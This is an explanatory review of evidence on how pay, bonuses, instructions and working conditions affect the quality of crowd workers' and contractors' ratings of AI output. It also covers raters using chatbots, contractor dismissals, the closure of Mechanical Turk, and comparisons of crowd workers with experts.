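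Yin and colleagues dropped workers who could not say afterwards whether the second bonus was higher, lower or the same. The results therefore cover only workers who noticed how their bonuses compared, and typical workers may react less strongly. Even so, a requester who starts a rating project with a generous bonus and then cuts it could get worse ratings after the cut. If the requester evaluated different AI systems before and after the cut, the comparison between them could also be distorted.

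Two of the schemes in Shaw and colleagues' experiment produced better work, which gives a hint about paying for opinions. According to Yin and colleagues, both made a worker's pay depend on other workers' responses, and one cut workers' pay when they disagreed with others. With so many schemes in one experiment, a single success could easily be luck. But the result suggests that comparing workers with each other can improve their work, at least where they have no shortcut to agreement.

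### When effort does not help

Even a large bonus did not clearly improve the quality of work on two transcription tasks. Ho and colleagues asked 220 workers to transcribe two images of handwriting, and offered some of them an extra dollar for getting 90% of the words right. They also asked 400 workers to transcribe ten short recordings of speakers with heavy accents, with a dollar for reaching 80%, 85% or 90%.

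The handwriting was so easy that workers without a bonus already got 95.2% of the words right, which left little room for improvement. On the harder of the two images, the bonus group scored 93.5% and the others 92.3%, a difference that could be due to chance.

The recordings were hard, and workers without a bonus got only 75.4% of the words right. Ability seems to have limited accuracy on this task, since a person who cannot make out a word after three hearings will probably not make it out after a fourth. Of the 97 words in the recordings, workers with a target of 85% did better on 52 and workers without a bonus did better on 44, which is about what one would expect if the bonus had no effect.

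Ho and colleagues measured effort by the time people spent. Among workers without a bonus, each extra minute was associated with 0.42 more typos found in proofreading and 0.17 more correct answers on the image pairs. Time and accuracy were not significantly related in either transcription task. A bonus improved results only in proofreading and the image pairs, the two tasks where spending more time was associated with better work.

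The pattern is neat but rests on four tasks, and the researchers acknowledge that it is a correlation. Workers who spend longer on proofreading may be more conscientious or better at spelling, and making a hasty person slow down might not make them a good proofreader. Independent laboratory evidence does support the pattern. Camerer and Hogarth reviewed 74 papers on incentives and found that paying for performance raised average results in tasks where trying harder helps, such as memory and clerical work.

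Ho and colleagues advise requesters to run a small trial at flat pay before offering a bonus, to see whether slower workers do better. In AI evaluation, slower raters would probably do better at checking a long answer for invented references, because a rater who looks up more references should catch more false ones, but probably not at judging a proof in an unfamiliar branch of mathematics. A single overall score can combine both kinds of judgement, in which case a bonus might improve only one of them.

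### Clear instructions against a bonus

Requesters can also spend their money on better instructions. Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2024), in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, tested both pay and instructions in one study. They recruited 307 people through Prolific, showed each of them 100 photographs of building entrances and asked whether a wheelchair user could enter without meeting a barrier.

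One group received only a general standard, that a wheelchair user must be able to enter without another person's help. Another received detailed rules, which ruled out steps, allowed a doorstep of up to two centimetres and required a handrail on any ramp. A third received the same rules without the handrail requirement or the figure for the doorstep. Half of the people in each group could also earn a £3 bonus if at least eight of ten randomly chosen answers were correct.

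People with the full rules labelled 85.6% of the photographs correctly, compared with 76.8% for those with incomplete rules and 74.9% for those with the general standard. The full rules gave a relative improvement of 14% over the standard. The bonus raised accuracy only from 78.2% to 80.1%, a relative improvement of between 2% and 3%. People with both the full rules and the bonus were the most accurate, at 86.7% (the abstract gives 87.5%).

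The bonus had a small effect even though £3 was a substantial addition to the base pay. This is true whether the base pay was £4.50 for a job that took less than five minutes on average, as Laux and colleagues report, or £4.50 an hour, as the instructions to workers described it. A person who raised their accuracy from 75% to 80% would have raised their chance of passing the check from about 53% to 68%, adding about 45p to their expected bonus.

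People offered the bonus spent 3.14 seconds on each photograph instead of 2.47, an increase of 27%. But the gain in accuracy was statistically significant only among those who had the full rules. Taking longer was also associated with better answers in that group, but not in the other two. Looking at a ramp for longer doesn't help someone who doesn't know that it needs a handrail. Whether a task is effort-responsive therefore depends on the instructions as well as the task.

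The results somewhat overstate the benefit of clear rules, because one of the researchers had created the answer key using the same rules that the best group received. A person in another group who thought that a gentle ramp without a handrail was accessible had given a reasonable answer to the question asked, but the researchers counted it as a mistake. People with only the general standard labelled 60% of the inaccessible entrances correctly, compared with 76% for people with the rules.

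The same thing can happen in AI evaluation. If a requester tells raters to prefer answers that cite sources, their ratings will match the requester's labels more closely. This is an improvement if the requester wants to know which model cites sources, but not if they want to know which answers people find more useful.

A rough calculation suggests that hiring more raters at the old rate might be cheaper than paying a bonus of this kind. Suppose raters were choosing the better of two chatbot answers and their mistakes were random. Raising their accuracy from 78.2% to 80.1% would be worth about as much as collecting 14% more votes. If about two-thirds of the raters earned the £3, the bonus would add roughly 45% to a base of £4.50.

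Extra votes could not replace clear rules so easily, because people who have never heard of the handrail rule will tend to make the same mistake about the same ramps. Adding votes does not average out this systematic error. The requester also has to pay a bonus every time, whereas the only extra cost of giving the rules to another worker comes from the 15% longer that people took to apply them.

### Different questions, different pay

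Robertson and Yoon (2019), in *You Get What You Pay For*, give some evidence that base pay and bonuses affect different kinds of work. They gave ten questions to 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers, with 250 workers under each of four pay schemes. Four questions required calculation, and the other six were logic questions that mainly required careful reading. The bonus was 10 cents for each correct answer.

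| Pay scheme | Base pay | Maximum bonus | Extra correct answers, maths (out of 4) | Extra correct answers, logic (out of 6) | Cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $0.50 | None | Baseline | Baseline | About $0.13 |
| Low with bonus | $0.25 | $1.00 | 0.39 | 0.18 (could be chance) | $0.18 |
| High | $1.50 | None | 0.17 (could be chance) | 0.59 | $0.35 |
| High with bonus | $1.25 | $1.00 | 0.42 | 0.63 | About $0.40 |

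The bonus improved the maths answers, while higher base pay improved the logic answers. Robertson and Yoon suggest that workers took the generous base pay as a sign that the requester had high standards and might reject poor work. Workers may also have hoped that careful work would get them invited to more well-paid jobs. The first explanation resembles the fear of rejection that Ho and colleagues describe.

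If the finding is right, requesters who want ratings of AI systems would do better to raise the base pay than to add a small bonus, because comparing two long answers takes careful reading more than calculation. But the result comes from only six logic questions, and Robertson and Yoon did not assign workers to pay schemes at random. They wanted to include the effect of pay on who takes the job, so they posted each scheme on a different day in December 2018 and excluded anyone who had already taken part.

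The groups could therefore have differed in ways that had nothing to do with pay. The low-paid group, which went first, had more people with education beyond a bachelor's degree. Robertson and Yoon argue that this should have helped the low-paid group, and so made the benefits of higher pay look smaller. That is plausible, but they could not rule out differences in traits they had not measured.

The data also cast doubt on time as a measure of effort. Workers under the first three schemes all averaged about six and a half minutes on the questions, but those with the bonus or the high base pay scored better than the low-paid group. People can read more attentively without taking longer, so a trial that tests only whether slower workers do better could miss a task on which pay would help.

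### Meaning and volunteers

Besides pay, a sense of purpose can make people care about a task. In *Breaking Monotony with Meaning* (2013), Chandler and Kapelner asked Mechanical Turk workers to label medical images. They told one group that they were marking tumour cells to help cancer researchers, gave another no context, and told a third that nobody would keep their labels. Compared with the group given no context, workers who knew about the cancer research did more labelling, with no significant change in quality. Workers who were told their labels would not be kept did about as much labelling as the group given no context, but did it less well.

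The second finding may matter more to requesters. Raters who suspect nobody will look at their answers have little reason to be careful, whatever they earn. Explaining what the ratings are for costs almost nothing, but requesters must avoid hinting at which system should win.

*Volunteering vs. Work for Pay*, by Mao, Kamar and colleagues, compared volunteers with Mechanical Turk workers on several payment schemes. The task came from Planet Hunters, where members of the public search records of starlight for the brief dips caused by passing planets. The study found that requesters could trade quality for speed through their choice of payment scheme. The volunteers had sought out an astronomy project, and people that interested in planets might also work carefully for pay, so comparing them with paid workers does not isolate the effect of money.

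### Reviews of the wider evidence

Economists and psychologists have run far more experiments on pay outside crowd platforms than on them, and several teams have combined the results in meta-analyses. Laux and colleagues cite three of these, from 1998, 2010 and 2022. In all three, financial incentives improved performance on uninteresting work, but the results for interesting work differed. Most labelling and rating jobs probably count as uninteresting, since they involve making the same kind of decision hundreds of times.

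Other meta-analyses differ on the size and nature of the benefit. Garbers and Konradt (2014) found that incentives have a positive effect on performance overall. Cerasoli and colleagues (2014) found that incentives predicted the quantity of people's work better than intrinsic motivation did, but predicted its quality less well. Cala and colleagues (2022) found that the average effect in field studies was close to zero after correcting for publication bias, the tendency of studies with striking results to be published more often than studies that find nothing.

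These studies measure different things, so their findings conflict less than they appear to. In one of the most influential studies of performance pay, the economist Edward Lazear found that workers at a car windscreen company installed more windscreens once the company paid them per windscreen instead of per hour. This kind of result is of little use to requesters, who can get more ratings by paying for more of them. They need to know whether each rating gets better, and the evidence on that is weaker.

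An average over all kinds of work can also hide the pattern in the crowd experiments. If a bonus helps with proofreading but not transcription, the average depends on how many studies of each kind researchers ran. Still, without evidence from a similar task, a requester has good reason to doubt that performance pay will improve the quality of ratings when the average effect is near zero.

### Experiments on opinions

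Nearly all of the crowd experiments used tasks with correct answers. Researchers could count typos, clicks or correctly transcribed words, and base bonuses on those counts. None of these experiments asked people to rate the output of an AI system.

The experiment closest to a rating task with a bonus was Harris (2011), which Ho and colleagues describe in an account of earlier work. Workers judged the relevance of résumés, and performance-based pay increased both the quality of their judgements and the time they spent. Comparing a résumé with a job is similar to comparing chatbot answers, because both involve reading a text and judging how well it suits a purpose. But Harris still needed a standard for what counted as a good judgement.

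Andersen and Lau (2018), in *Pay Rates and Subject Performance in Social Science Experiments*, studied judgements for which no such standard exists. They paid 364 Mechanical Turk workers $2, $4, $6 or $8 each to take part in a simulated election campaign that could last up to an hour. Participants chose which information about the candidates to open, then voted and said how confident they were. Andersen and Lau recruited workers at each rate in separate batches, so pay was again not cleanly randomised.

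They found almost no sign that pay mattered. Of 36 measures of who took part, how closely they paid attention, how much they read and how they judged the candidates, only two differed significantly between pay rates, about as many as chance alone would produce. One was the number of items people opened during the primary campaign, which did not rise or fall consistently with pay. The $8 group opened the most and the $6 group the fewest. On the other measure, better-paid people were less confident about one of their votes.

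The lowest-paid group, who received $2, showed a hint of inattention. During the primary campaign, messages popped up on the screen to check whether people were watching. Between 86% and 88% of the $2 group passed the last two checks, compared with everyone in the other groups. The difference was not statistically significant, and it did not recur in the general election that followed, when people should have been more tired. With 70 to 99 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only fairly large differences, of about 0.4 standard deviations or more. Andersen and Lau also ran a four-minute survey with a much larger sample and again found no systematic effect of pay.

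The votes are the closest thing in this literature to a ranking of AI systems. The Democratic candidate for the executive office won at every pay rate, with 66.0% of the vote among people paid $2, 66.7% at $4, 62.6% at $6 and 68.1% at $8.

This is only partly reassuring, because most of the participants were Democrats, who could vote for their party's candidate without reading anything. Inattention could do much more harm when raters compare two anonymous chatbot answers, since they have no party label to guide them and may fall back on length or confident wording. To test this, researchers would have to assign pay at random, have people at each pay rate judge the same answers, and check whether each group preferred the same system.

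## Earnings, worker reports and conduct on rating platforms

Experiments can show how changing pay affects workers, but not what raters ordinarily earn or how they behave in everyday work. The most detailed record of ordinary earnings is *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Hara et al., 2018), which used a browser plug-in to follow 2,676 workers through 3.8 million tasks. The median wage was about $2 an hour, and only 4% of workers earned more than $7.25, the US federal minimum wage. The average requester paid more than $11 an hour, but low-paying requesters posted much more work.

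Papers that cite the study by Hara and colleagues give different median wages. Kummerfeld (2021), in *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing*, gives $2.54 an hour, while Huang and colleagues give $1.77, with a mean of $3.13. The medians probably differ because Hara and colleagues calculated wages in several ways, and the results depended on how they counted unpaid time. Workers chose whether to install the study's plug-in, so the sample may not be typical.

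Other platforms paid somewhat more. A meta-analysis of 105 wage figures from 22 platforms and eight countries put average pay for microtasks, which take seconds or minutes, below $6 an hour. Online freelancers, who do longer jobs such as programming, earned roughly three times as much. The search for studies ended in March 2022, before ChatGPT was released, so the figures come from a time when few people rated chatbots for a living.

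Wage studies can overstate or understate pay. Most of those in the meta-analysis ignored unpaid time, which makes pay look higher than it was. Studies that ask workers how long a task took may make pay look lower, because workers tend to overestimate their working time by 38%, as Whiting and colleagues found (cited by Huang and colleagues). At that rate, a task that paid $10 an hour would seem to pay about $7.25.

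### Unpaid time and qualification labour

Suppose a task pays 10 cents and takes one minute, which looks like $6 an hour. A worker who spends 15 minutes of every hour looking for tasks finishes 45 of them and earns $4.50. If requesters reject 5% of the work, hourly earnings fall to about $4.28. Time spent on tasks the worker abandons reduces them further.

Hourly contracts can include unpaid time too. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes a British worker, John, whose pay started at $15 an hour, just above the UK minimum wage at the time. Over three months he did about 36 hours of paid work and 12 hours of unpaid training, so his effective pay was about $11.25 an hour.

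Many requesters on Mechanical Turk admitted only workers with a long record of approved tasks, so newcomers had to build up that record on worse-paid work to qualify for better jobs. Kummerfeld calls this qualification labour. In Hara and colleagues' data, 19% of tasks were restricted to workers with a minimum number of past approvals, and the restricted tasks paid a median of $4.14 an hour.

Kummerfeld concluded from forums, blogs and courses for requesters that 5,000 approved tasks was a common requirement. Workers on Reddit said they had taken from a month to a year to reach it, with a median of 2.25 months. Kummerfeld assumed a 20-hour week, so the median comes to almost 200 hours, or 140 seconds a task. That is only about five 40-hour weeks, though the paper's abstract describes the effort as full-time. At $2.54 an hour, a worker would earn about $500 in that time, compared with about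 $1,400 at the federal minimum wage.

This estimate is rough because it rests on a handful of posts by people who reached 5,000 tasks and chose to write about it, and it leaves out everyone who gave up. Still, it shows how a requester can pay $12 an hour and feel generous while recruiting only people who have already done months of underpaid work.

Requesters set these thresholds because they expect experienced workers to do better. Kummerfeld tested this with two tasks. In one, 216 workers marked every mention of two particular people or things in a text. In the other, 224 workers rated how positive or negative ten short passages were. Workers with approval rates below 99% did badly on both tasks. Among the rest, workers with longer records did better on the first task, but those with mid-length records did worst on the second. Kummerfeld concluded that requesters could set the threshold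 at 2,500 tasks without much loss of quality.

The approval rate was the more useful filter, but it gave requesters considerable power over workers. Two rejections in a worker's first 100 tasks lowered the rate to 98%, whether or not they were justified.

### What AI companies pay now

AI companies now hire many raters through contractors that pay by the hour, at widely varying rates. The highest paid are specialists working through Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to train and test AI models. Some earn $1,000 an hour, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026). Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, has said the company pays $95 an hour on average.

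A single high earner can raise average pay well above what most workers earn. If nineteen people earned $50 an hour and one earned $1,000, the average would be $97.50. Business Insider reported in late 2025 that one Mercor project paid $16 an hour. Some of Mercor's contractors had earned as much as $60 an hour on earlier projects, and one worker said that people had wanted to boycott the $16 project but couldn't afford to.

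Other generalist raters earn similar amounts. Casilli's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* quotes the newspaper's report on GlobalLogic, a contractor whose staff rate chatbot answers for a large technology company. Workers said pay started at $16 an hour for generalists and $21 for "super raters", many of them former teachers. A freelance journalist told Nieman Lab that most of her projects on Outlier, another AI training platform, averaged $17 to $20 an hour.

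OpenAI's Project Lily pays more for work that does not obviously require a specialist. Cox's investigation for the news site 404 Media, *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (2026), found that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations. A reviewer reads the user's prompt, summarises what the user wants, then rates and criticises several possible answers. One reviewer called the work "very rote" but earned more than $50 an hour, according to *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026), Tech Times UK's summary of 404 Media's reporting.

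All these figures come from executives, a few workers and journalists seeking newsworthy cases, so they can't substitute for a wage survey. They are still evidence against describing AI raters in general as earning $2 an hour.

### How often researchers disclose pay

Published evaluations ought to be a better source of information on pay, and their reporting has improved. In the audit by Kunilovskaya and colleagues, the share of tasks with no information on pay fell from 62.5% in papers from 2018–2021 to 36.7% in papers from 2022–2025. The share with a specific figure rose from 18.1% to 31.8%.

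Most of the improvement came from more authors mentioning pay at all. Among tasks they described as paid, authors gave an amount for 64% in the earlier period and 66% in the later one. That amount may be a sum per task or a total for the project, which readers can't convert to an hourly wage without knowing how long the work took.

Papers that evaluate AI models are less likely to report pay than papers that build datasets, so the critics' claim is hardest to check in evaluation papers, where it matters most. Kunilovskaya and colleagues warn that a paper not mentioning pay does not mean its raters were unpaid. In 2022, the main conferences in the field introduced a checklist covering how authors treat human subjects and annotators. Reporting of all kinds of detail kept improving afterwards, but more slowly.

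### What workers say harms quality

Huang and colleagues surveyed Mechanical Turk workers about what affects their effort. Of the roughly 150 who gave usable responses, 73% said a bonus would make them try harder, and 49% said higher ordinary pay would. Some added that a bonus motivates them only if they trust the requester to pay it. On average, the lowest pay respondents would accept for a task was $13.72 an hour.

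Some workers thought pay could be too high, even though workers have an obvious interest in telling requesters that higher pay improves quality. One explained that workers rush through very well-paid batches to do as many tasks as possible before others take them all. Huang and colleagues add that high pay attracts spammers, which puts careful workers under more pressure to hurry. A requester could reduce this problem by limiting how many tasks each person may do.

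Nearly a third of workers also said that how hard a task was to understand affected how much effort they put in. When a question confused them, 69% wanted to know its purpose and half wanted more context. Some requesters set minimum response times to stop people from rushing, but workers said they often did something else until the time was up. Researchers who use response time as a measure of care would count that time as effort.

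These respondents had approval rates of at least 97% and were willing to take a $2.50 survey on Mechanical Turk, so the sample excluded workers who had left because of the pay or whose approval rates had fallen below 97% after a run of rejections. Most respondents (70%) said they earned more on Mechanical Turk than they could elsewhere, which is hard to reconcile with the wages that Hara and colleagues recorded. Either the survey reached unusually successful workers, or some people answered carelessly.

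*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a Communications Workers of America report, draws on a survey of 160 US data workers and interviews with 15, conducted by the union's Alphabet branch and TechEquity, an advocacy group. These contract workers reported a median wage of $15 an hour and a median of 29 paid hours a week. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said they were paid for that time. Someone with 29 paid hours at $15 and eight unpaid hours of waiting averages about $11.76 an hour across all 37.

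Workers often complained about time limits. Many employers give them an average estimated time for each task, and more than half of those who had such a target felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. 87% said they regularly received tasks they had not been trained enough to do. Workers also complained about unclear performance measures and unpaid training.

If the targets are really too short, raising the hourly rate would not solve the problem. Hourly workers have no financial reason to rush until the employer adds a time target, and then even well-paid workers have to choose between accuracy and keeping their jobs. Some employers build the target into the pay. A worker writing in The Spinoff earned $25 an hour for a set number of minutes on each task, then around $14 an hour until the task timed out. If the higher rate lasted 20 minutes, a rater who took 40 minutes to check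 an answer properly would average $19.50 an hour, while one who finished in 20 would earn $25 an hour.

The union's sample is small, and the organisations behind the survey campaign for better conditions. People with grievances also have more reason to answer such a survey. The respondents do many kinds of data work, so the results are not specific to rating. The survey recorded workers' opinions of their accuracy but did not measure it. The workers' complaints are still plausible, because they concern specific working conditions that a requester could change and test.

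### Raters who use AI

In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) estimated that 33% to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers used a language model when asked to summarise the abstracts of medical papers. They repeated a task from before ChatGPT and trained a classifier to distinguish the older human summaries from ones that a language model had written. They also recorded keystrokes to see whether workers typed or pasted their text.

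The range reflects different ways of combining the evidence. The sample was only 46 summaries, so chance alone could move either end of the range by about 14 percentage points. The researchers also chose a task that is tedious for people and easy for a chatbot, and they warned that the result might not apply to other work.

Later studies found similar rates on Prolific. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, by most of the same team, again used a summarising task and estimated that around 30% of workers used a language model when nobody told them not to. Asking workers not to use one and making it harder, for example by blocking copy and paste, cut the rate by about half. Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025) asked people directly, and 34% said they had used language models to help answer open-ended survey questions.

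All of these studies concern writing, and none measures how often people use AI to choose between two answers. A click leaves no text for a classifier to examine. A rater who only wants to finish quickly also has less reason to use AI for this task, because clicking at random is faster than copying two long answers into a chatbot. AI becomes more attractive when the requester checks the work or asks for a written explanation, because random clicking no longer passes.

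The bonuses that economists recommend for passing quality checks could reward raters for using AI. A rater who pastes every comparison into a good chatbot would probably pass most golden questions and answer repeated items fairly consistently. Raters who used the same chatbot would also agree with each other more often, so the requester might think the ratings were unusually reliable. If the requester then used those ratings to test an automated rater, the test would partly compare one language model with another.

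### Dismissals among OpenAI's contractors

AI companies know that some contractors use AI to do their work. For *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) interviewed three contractors on various OpenAI projects, which can involve more than 10,000 people, according to an internal document. Two said that contractors had lost their jobs for using AI, and one claimed that "tons" had been caught. Mercor, which had employed two of the three, said it removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task.

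The companies rely on other contractors to catch workers who use AI. These reviewers look for signs such as repetitive wording, typical AI punctuation and very fast work. They may not use AI-detection software, which their instructions describe as unreliable, or tell suspects what gave them away. Reviewers working this way will miss some people who use AI and accuse some who don't, so the number of dismissals is a poor guide to how common AI use is.

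One contractor admitted to using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter. The contractor said they had "needed a little boost" and felt neither joy in the work nor that they were contributing to society. This fits the experiment in which workers did worse after learning that nobody would keep their labels, though one person's explanation after being fired is weak evidence.

Another contractor, who had trained models for various AI companies, said they sometimes chose at random without looking at the results and sometimes deliberately picked the worst one to sabotage the training. If 10% of raters click at random, a model that careful raters prefer 55% of the time is chosen 54.5% of the time. If that 10% always choose the opposite of what a careful rater would, it is chosen 54% of the time. Sabotage of this kind reduces the model's lead over an even split by twice as much as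 random clicking, but more than half of the raters would have to do it to reverse the ranking.

It would be useful to know what these people earned, because if raters cheat at $50 an hour, poor pay can't be the only cause. The Project Lily reviewer whose rate became public does earn that much. But the dismissed contractors worked on a range of projects, and the saboteur had worked for several companies, so some or all of them may have earned far less.

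Even if contractors did earn $50 an hour, economic theory would not predict that good pay alone would keep them honest. Suppose a contractor expects another 200 hours of work at that rate and could earn $20 an hour elsewhere. Losing the job would cost $6,000, so if using AI carries a 2% chance of dismissal, its expected cost is $120. If the contractor expects only 40 more hours of work, the expected cost falls to $24.

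Contractors often have good reason to expect the work to end soon. A screenwriter whose account appears in Longreads (2026) was hired for and dismissed from seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026. Mercor told the writer that it tries to give as much notice as possible when projects change. According to Tech Times UK, the Project Lily reviewer said that the rules also shifted constantly and often contradicted each other. This would make it harder for a careful rater to know what the company wanted.

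### Comparing well-paid and badly paid raters

A rater's hourly earnings depend partly on how carefully they work, so comparing conduct across jobs by hourly earnings can mislead. Kummerfeld paid 80 cents for a task that involved rating short passages, expecting it to take four minutes, or $12 an hour. Three workers who reviewed the task online reported earning $22.15, $48.00 and $50.53 an hour, because they had finished much faster. Kummerfeld took the poor results from some groups on this task as a sign that paying more does not by itself produce better work. But someone who skims the task in one minute earns $48 an hour by doing so, which means high earnings and poor work can go together even if a higher rate would make people more careful.

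The jobs also differ in hiring and supervision. A Mercor contractor has passed an interview and works under reviewers who look for AI use, while a crowd worker may have passed only an approval-rate filter.

Projects that check for misconduct are also more likely to find it. A requester who pays 5 cents a task and lets the platform approve all work automatically will not find out how many workers used a chatbot. Counting dismissals would therefore make well-supervised, well-paid projects look worse than badly paid ones. None of these projects assigned pay at random, so their records cannot separate the effect of pay from that of other factors.

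### The closure of Mechanical Turk

News that Amazon would close Mechanical Turk on 30 September 2026 broke on 25 August, when some users saw a yellow banner on the site. The only reason Amazon gave there was that it regularly evaluates its services and had decided on the closure after an assessment. Two days later, it sent a bulk email thanking people for their contributions and urging them to update their payment details.

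Kauffman (2026) gives a worker's view of the closure in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*. Kauffman relied on the platform as a full-time job after falling ill, and later became an organiser for the worker-run group Turkopticon. Most of the workers Kauffman encountered learned of the closure from one another, not from Amazon. Kauffman objects that people in more than 200 countries had about a month to replace the income, and that Amazon built a business on underpaid work and then walked away. Other workers may not share this view, but Kauffman had years of contact with them.

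The closure of Mechanical Turk does not prove that AI no longer needs human raters. Language models can now do much of the transcription and simple labelling that workers did on the platform, and this may well have reduced demand. But the platform could also have lost business to rivals, or become less useful as workers began to answer with chatbots. Readers cannot tell from Amazon's announcement which of these explanations is correct.

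Meanwhile, demand for human judgement had shifted towards evaluating models' output. In the sample of Kunilovskaya and colleagues, the number of such tasks rose from 380 in 2018–2021 to 1,043 in 2022–2025. The number of crowdsourced tasks of all kinds also rose, from 358 to 476, though their share fell by almost half. Part of this increase reflects the growth of the field, but the figures suggest that researchers had not stopped asking people for judgements.

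The leading AI companies also still pay people to judge their models' answers, even though they have some of the best automated raters in the world. In the same month that Mechanical Turk closed, OpenAI had hundreds of contractors on Project Lily alone, and Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that it also uses human review to improve its models. *Humans Are Reading Copilot Prompts* (Cox, 2026) found contractors reviewing the prompts and images that people gave to Microsoft's Copilot. These companies have not found human judgement worthless, though they might be slow to change, or might want human ratings mainly to train and check the automated ones.

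Most of the experiments on pay used Mechanical Turk, and since its closure nobody can repeat them with the same workers, approval rates and threat of rejection. Researchers can run new experiments on Prolific or with hourly contractors, but if the results differ, it will be hard to tell whether the old findings were wrong or the new workers respond differently to pay.

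## Crowd workers compared with experts in rating AI output

Much of the case against crowd ratings rests on studies in which crowd workers and experts judged the same machine-written text and reached different conclusions. One of the most detailed is *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer, 2021). The researchers took 200 prompts from a Reddit writing forum, each with a story by a user, and had GPT-2, a language model from 2019, write another story for each prompt. They cut all the stories to 150 words or fewer and did not tell raters that a machine had written some of them.

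Raters scored each story from 1 to 5 for grammar, coherence, relevance to the prompt and likability. Three Mechanical Turk workers rated each story, and each worker received 20 cents per story, which the researchers expected to come to at least $14 an hour. For the main comparison, the researchers used only workers from English-speaking countries with at least 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate above 90%. Three English teachers the researchers knew personally each received $125 to rate all 400 stories, or about 31 cents a story.

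The ranges in the table come from three separate days on which different workers rated the human stories.

| Raters | Stories | Grammar | Coherence | Relevance | Likability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, one story at a time | Human | 3.86–4.00 | 3.92–4.11 | 3.46–3.71 | 3.37–3.73 |
| Workers, one story at a time | GPT-2 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 3.44 | 3.42 |
| Workers, side by side | Human | 3.83 | 3.83 | 3.49 | 3.48 |
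| Workers, side by side | GPT-2 | 3.82 | 3.39 | 2.70 | 2.99 |
| Teachers, one story at a time | Human | 4.50 | 4.38 | 3.82 | 3.69 |
| Teachers, one story at a time | GPT-2 | 4.56 | 3.73 | 2.54 | 2.96 |

Workers who saw one story at a time did not reliably rate the human stories higher, even though GPT-2's stories often strayed from the prompt. The teachers clearly preferred the human stories on everything except grammar, which was good in GPT-2's stories. Three other teachers, hired for $175 each through the freelance site Upwork, also preferred the human stories.

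Workers began to tell the two stories for a prompt apart when they saw them side by side. Their ratings of the two stories' coherence, relevance and likability then differed by about two-thirds as much as the teachers' ratings did. They earned 35 cents per pair, less per story than before, so higher pay cannot explain the improvement. Karpinska and colleagues suggest that workers who see only incoherent stories start to rate generously, and that seeing a human-written story alongside makes them stricter again.

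Some workers were also careless. On average, 42% of the ratings came from workers who typically spent less than 40 seconds on a story. At 20 cents a story, those workers earned more than $18 an hour, and one with a median time of 13 seconds earned about $55 an hour. Raising the entry requirements to 10,000 approved tasks and a 99% approval rate did not notably change the share of hasty ratings.

The teachers had an advantage besides their training. They rated the 200 human stories first and the GPT-2 stories a week later, so they already had a standard in mind. They said they needed 10 to 20 stories to settle on how to use the scale, while most workers rated only one or two. But when two of the teachers met to re-rate the stories they had disagreed on most, one of them gave a different score than before in about 20% of cases.

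### Judging form instead of content

Gillick and Liu (2010), in *Non-Expert Evaluation of Summarization Systems is Risky*, asked Mechanical Turk workers to rate news summaries by eight systems that experts had already scored in a competition. One system copied the opening sentences of the most recent article. Experts ranked it sixth for overall quality, but the workers ranked it first, in a virtual tie with the experts' favourite. Both groups rated it the best written, as one might expect of sentences written by a journalist, and the workers seem to have mistaken good writing for good content.

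The conditions may have encouraged this. To save time, Gillick and Liu gave workers two expert summaries to compare with instead of the ten original articles. They also warned that they would reject scores that strayed from other workers' average, which gives people a reason to follow the most obvious cue. They tried two pay rates and rejected more work at 10 cents a task than at 7. They suspected that the higher rate attracted people who cared more about money, but they did not assign the rates at random.

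Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, asked 780 Mechanical Turk workers whether a person or a machine had written each of five passages. Workers were right 57.9% of the time when the machine was GPT-2 and 49.9% of the time, no better than chance, when it was its successor, GPT-3. In a sample of 150 explanations that workers in the GPT-3 groups gave for their answers, 47% of the points concerned form, such as spelling and style, and 25% content. Some workers took spelling mistakes as a sign of a human author and others as a sign of a machine.

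Short training sessions before the task raised accuracy to 55% at most. This study had no expert group, but Gehrmann and colleagues describe other studies in which researchers needed English teachers or trained raters to tell human from machine text.

*Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) allows a closer comparison, because crowd workers and professional translators rated translations on the same scale from 0 to 6. For Chinese to English, the professionals rated the two human translations above all eight machine translations. The crowd workers' ratings placed the human translations second and seventh, and their average scores for all ten translations were within 0.28 points of one another.

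For English to German, the crowd ranked two human translations highest but placed a third, which linguists had deliberately paraphrased as freely as they could, below two machine translations. The professionals ranked the paraphrase above every machine translation. Freitag and colleagues conclude that crowd workers favour literal translations, which are easier to check. A separate group of professionals, who marked individual errors and counted serious ones more heavily, produced much the same ranking as the professionals who gave scores. Random error may explain some of the crowd's misrankings, since only one crowd worker rated each passage, compared with three professionals.

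In *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (Ul Haq, Castilho and Graham, 2025), Mechanical Turk workers rated German-to-English translations from 2022, and the human translation came last of ten. The ranking used only scores from the roughly 20% of workers who passed the quality checks, so inattention is an unlikely explanation. The method may explain the result, because workers compared each translation with another human translation and could mark down a good one for using different words. The annual competition that supplied the translations has since given priority to professional translators.

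### Stronger models and recent comparisons

GPT-2 and the translation systems of 2020 were far weaker than today's models, so these studies cannot show how well crowd workers rate current AI. Better models make fewer mistakes that a hurried reader would notice, so careless rating should do more harm. Some expert knowledge also becomes less useful, since a teacher trained to spot bad grammar will rarely find any.

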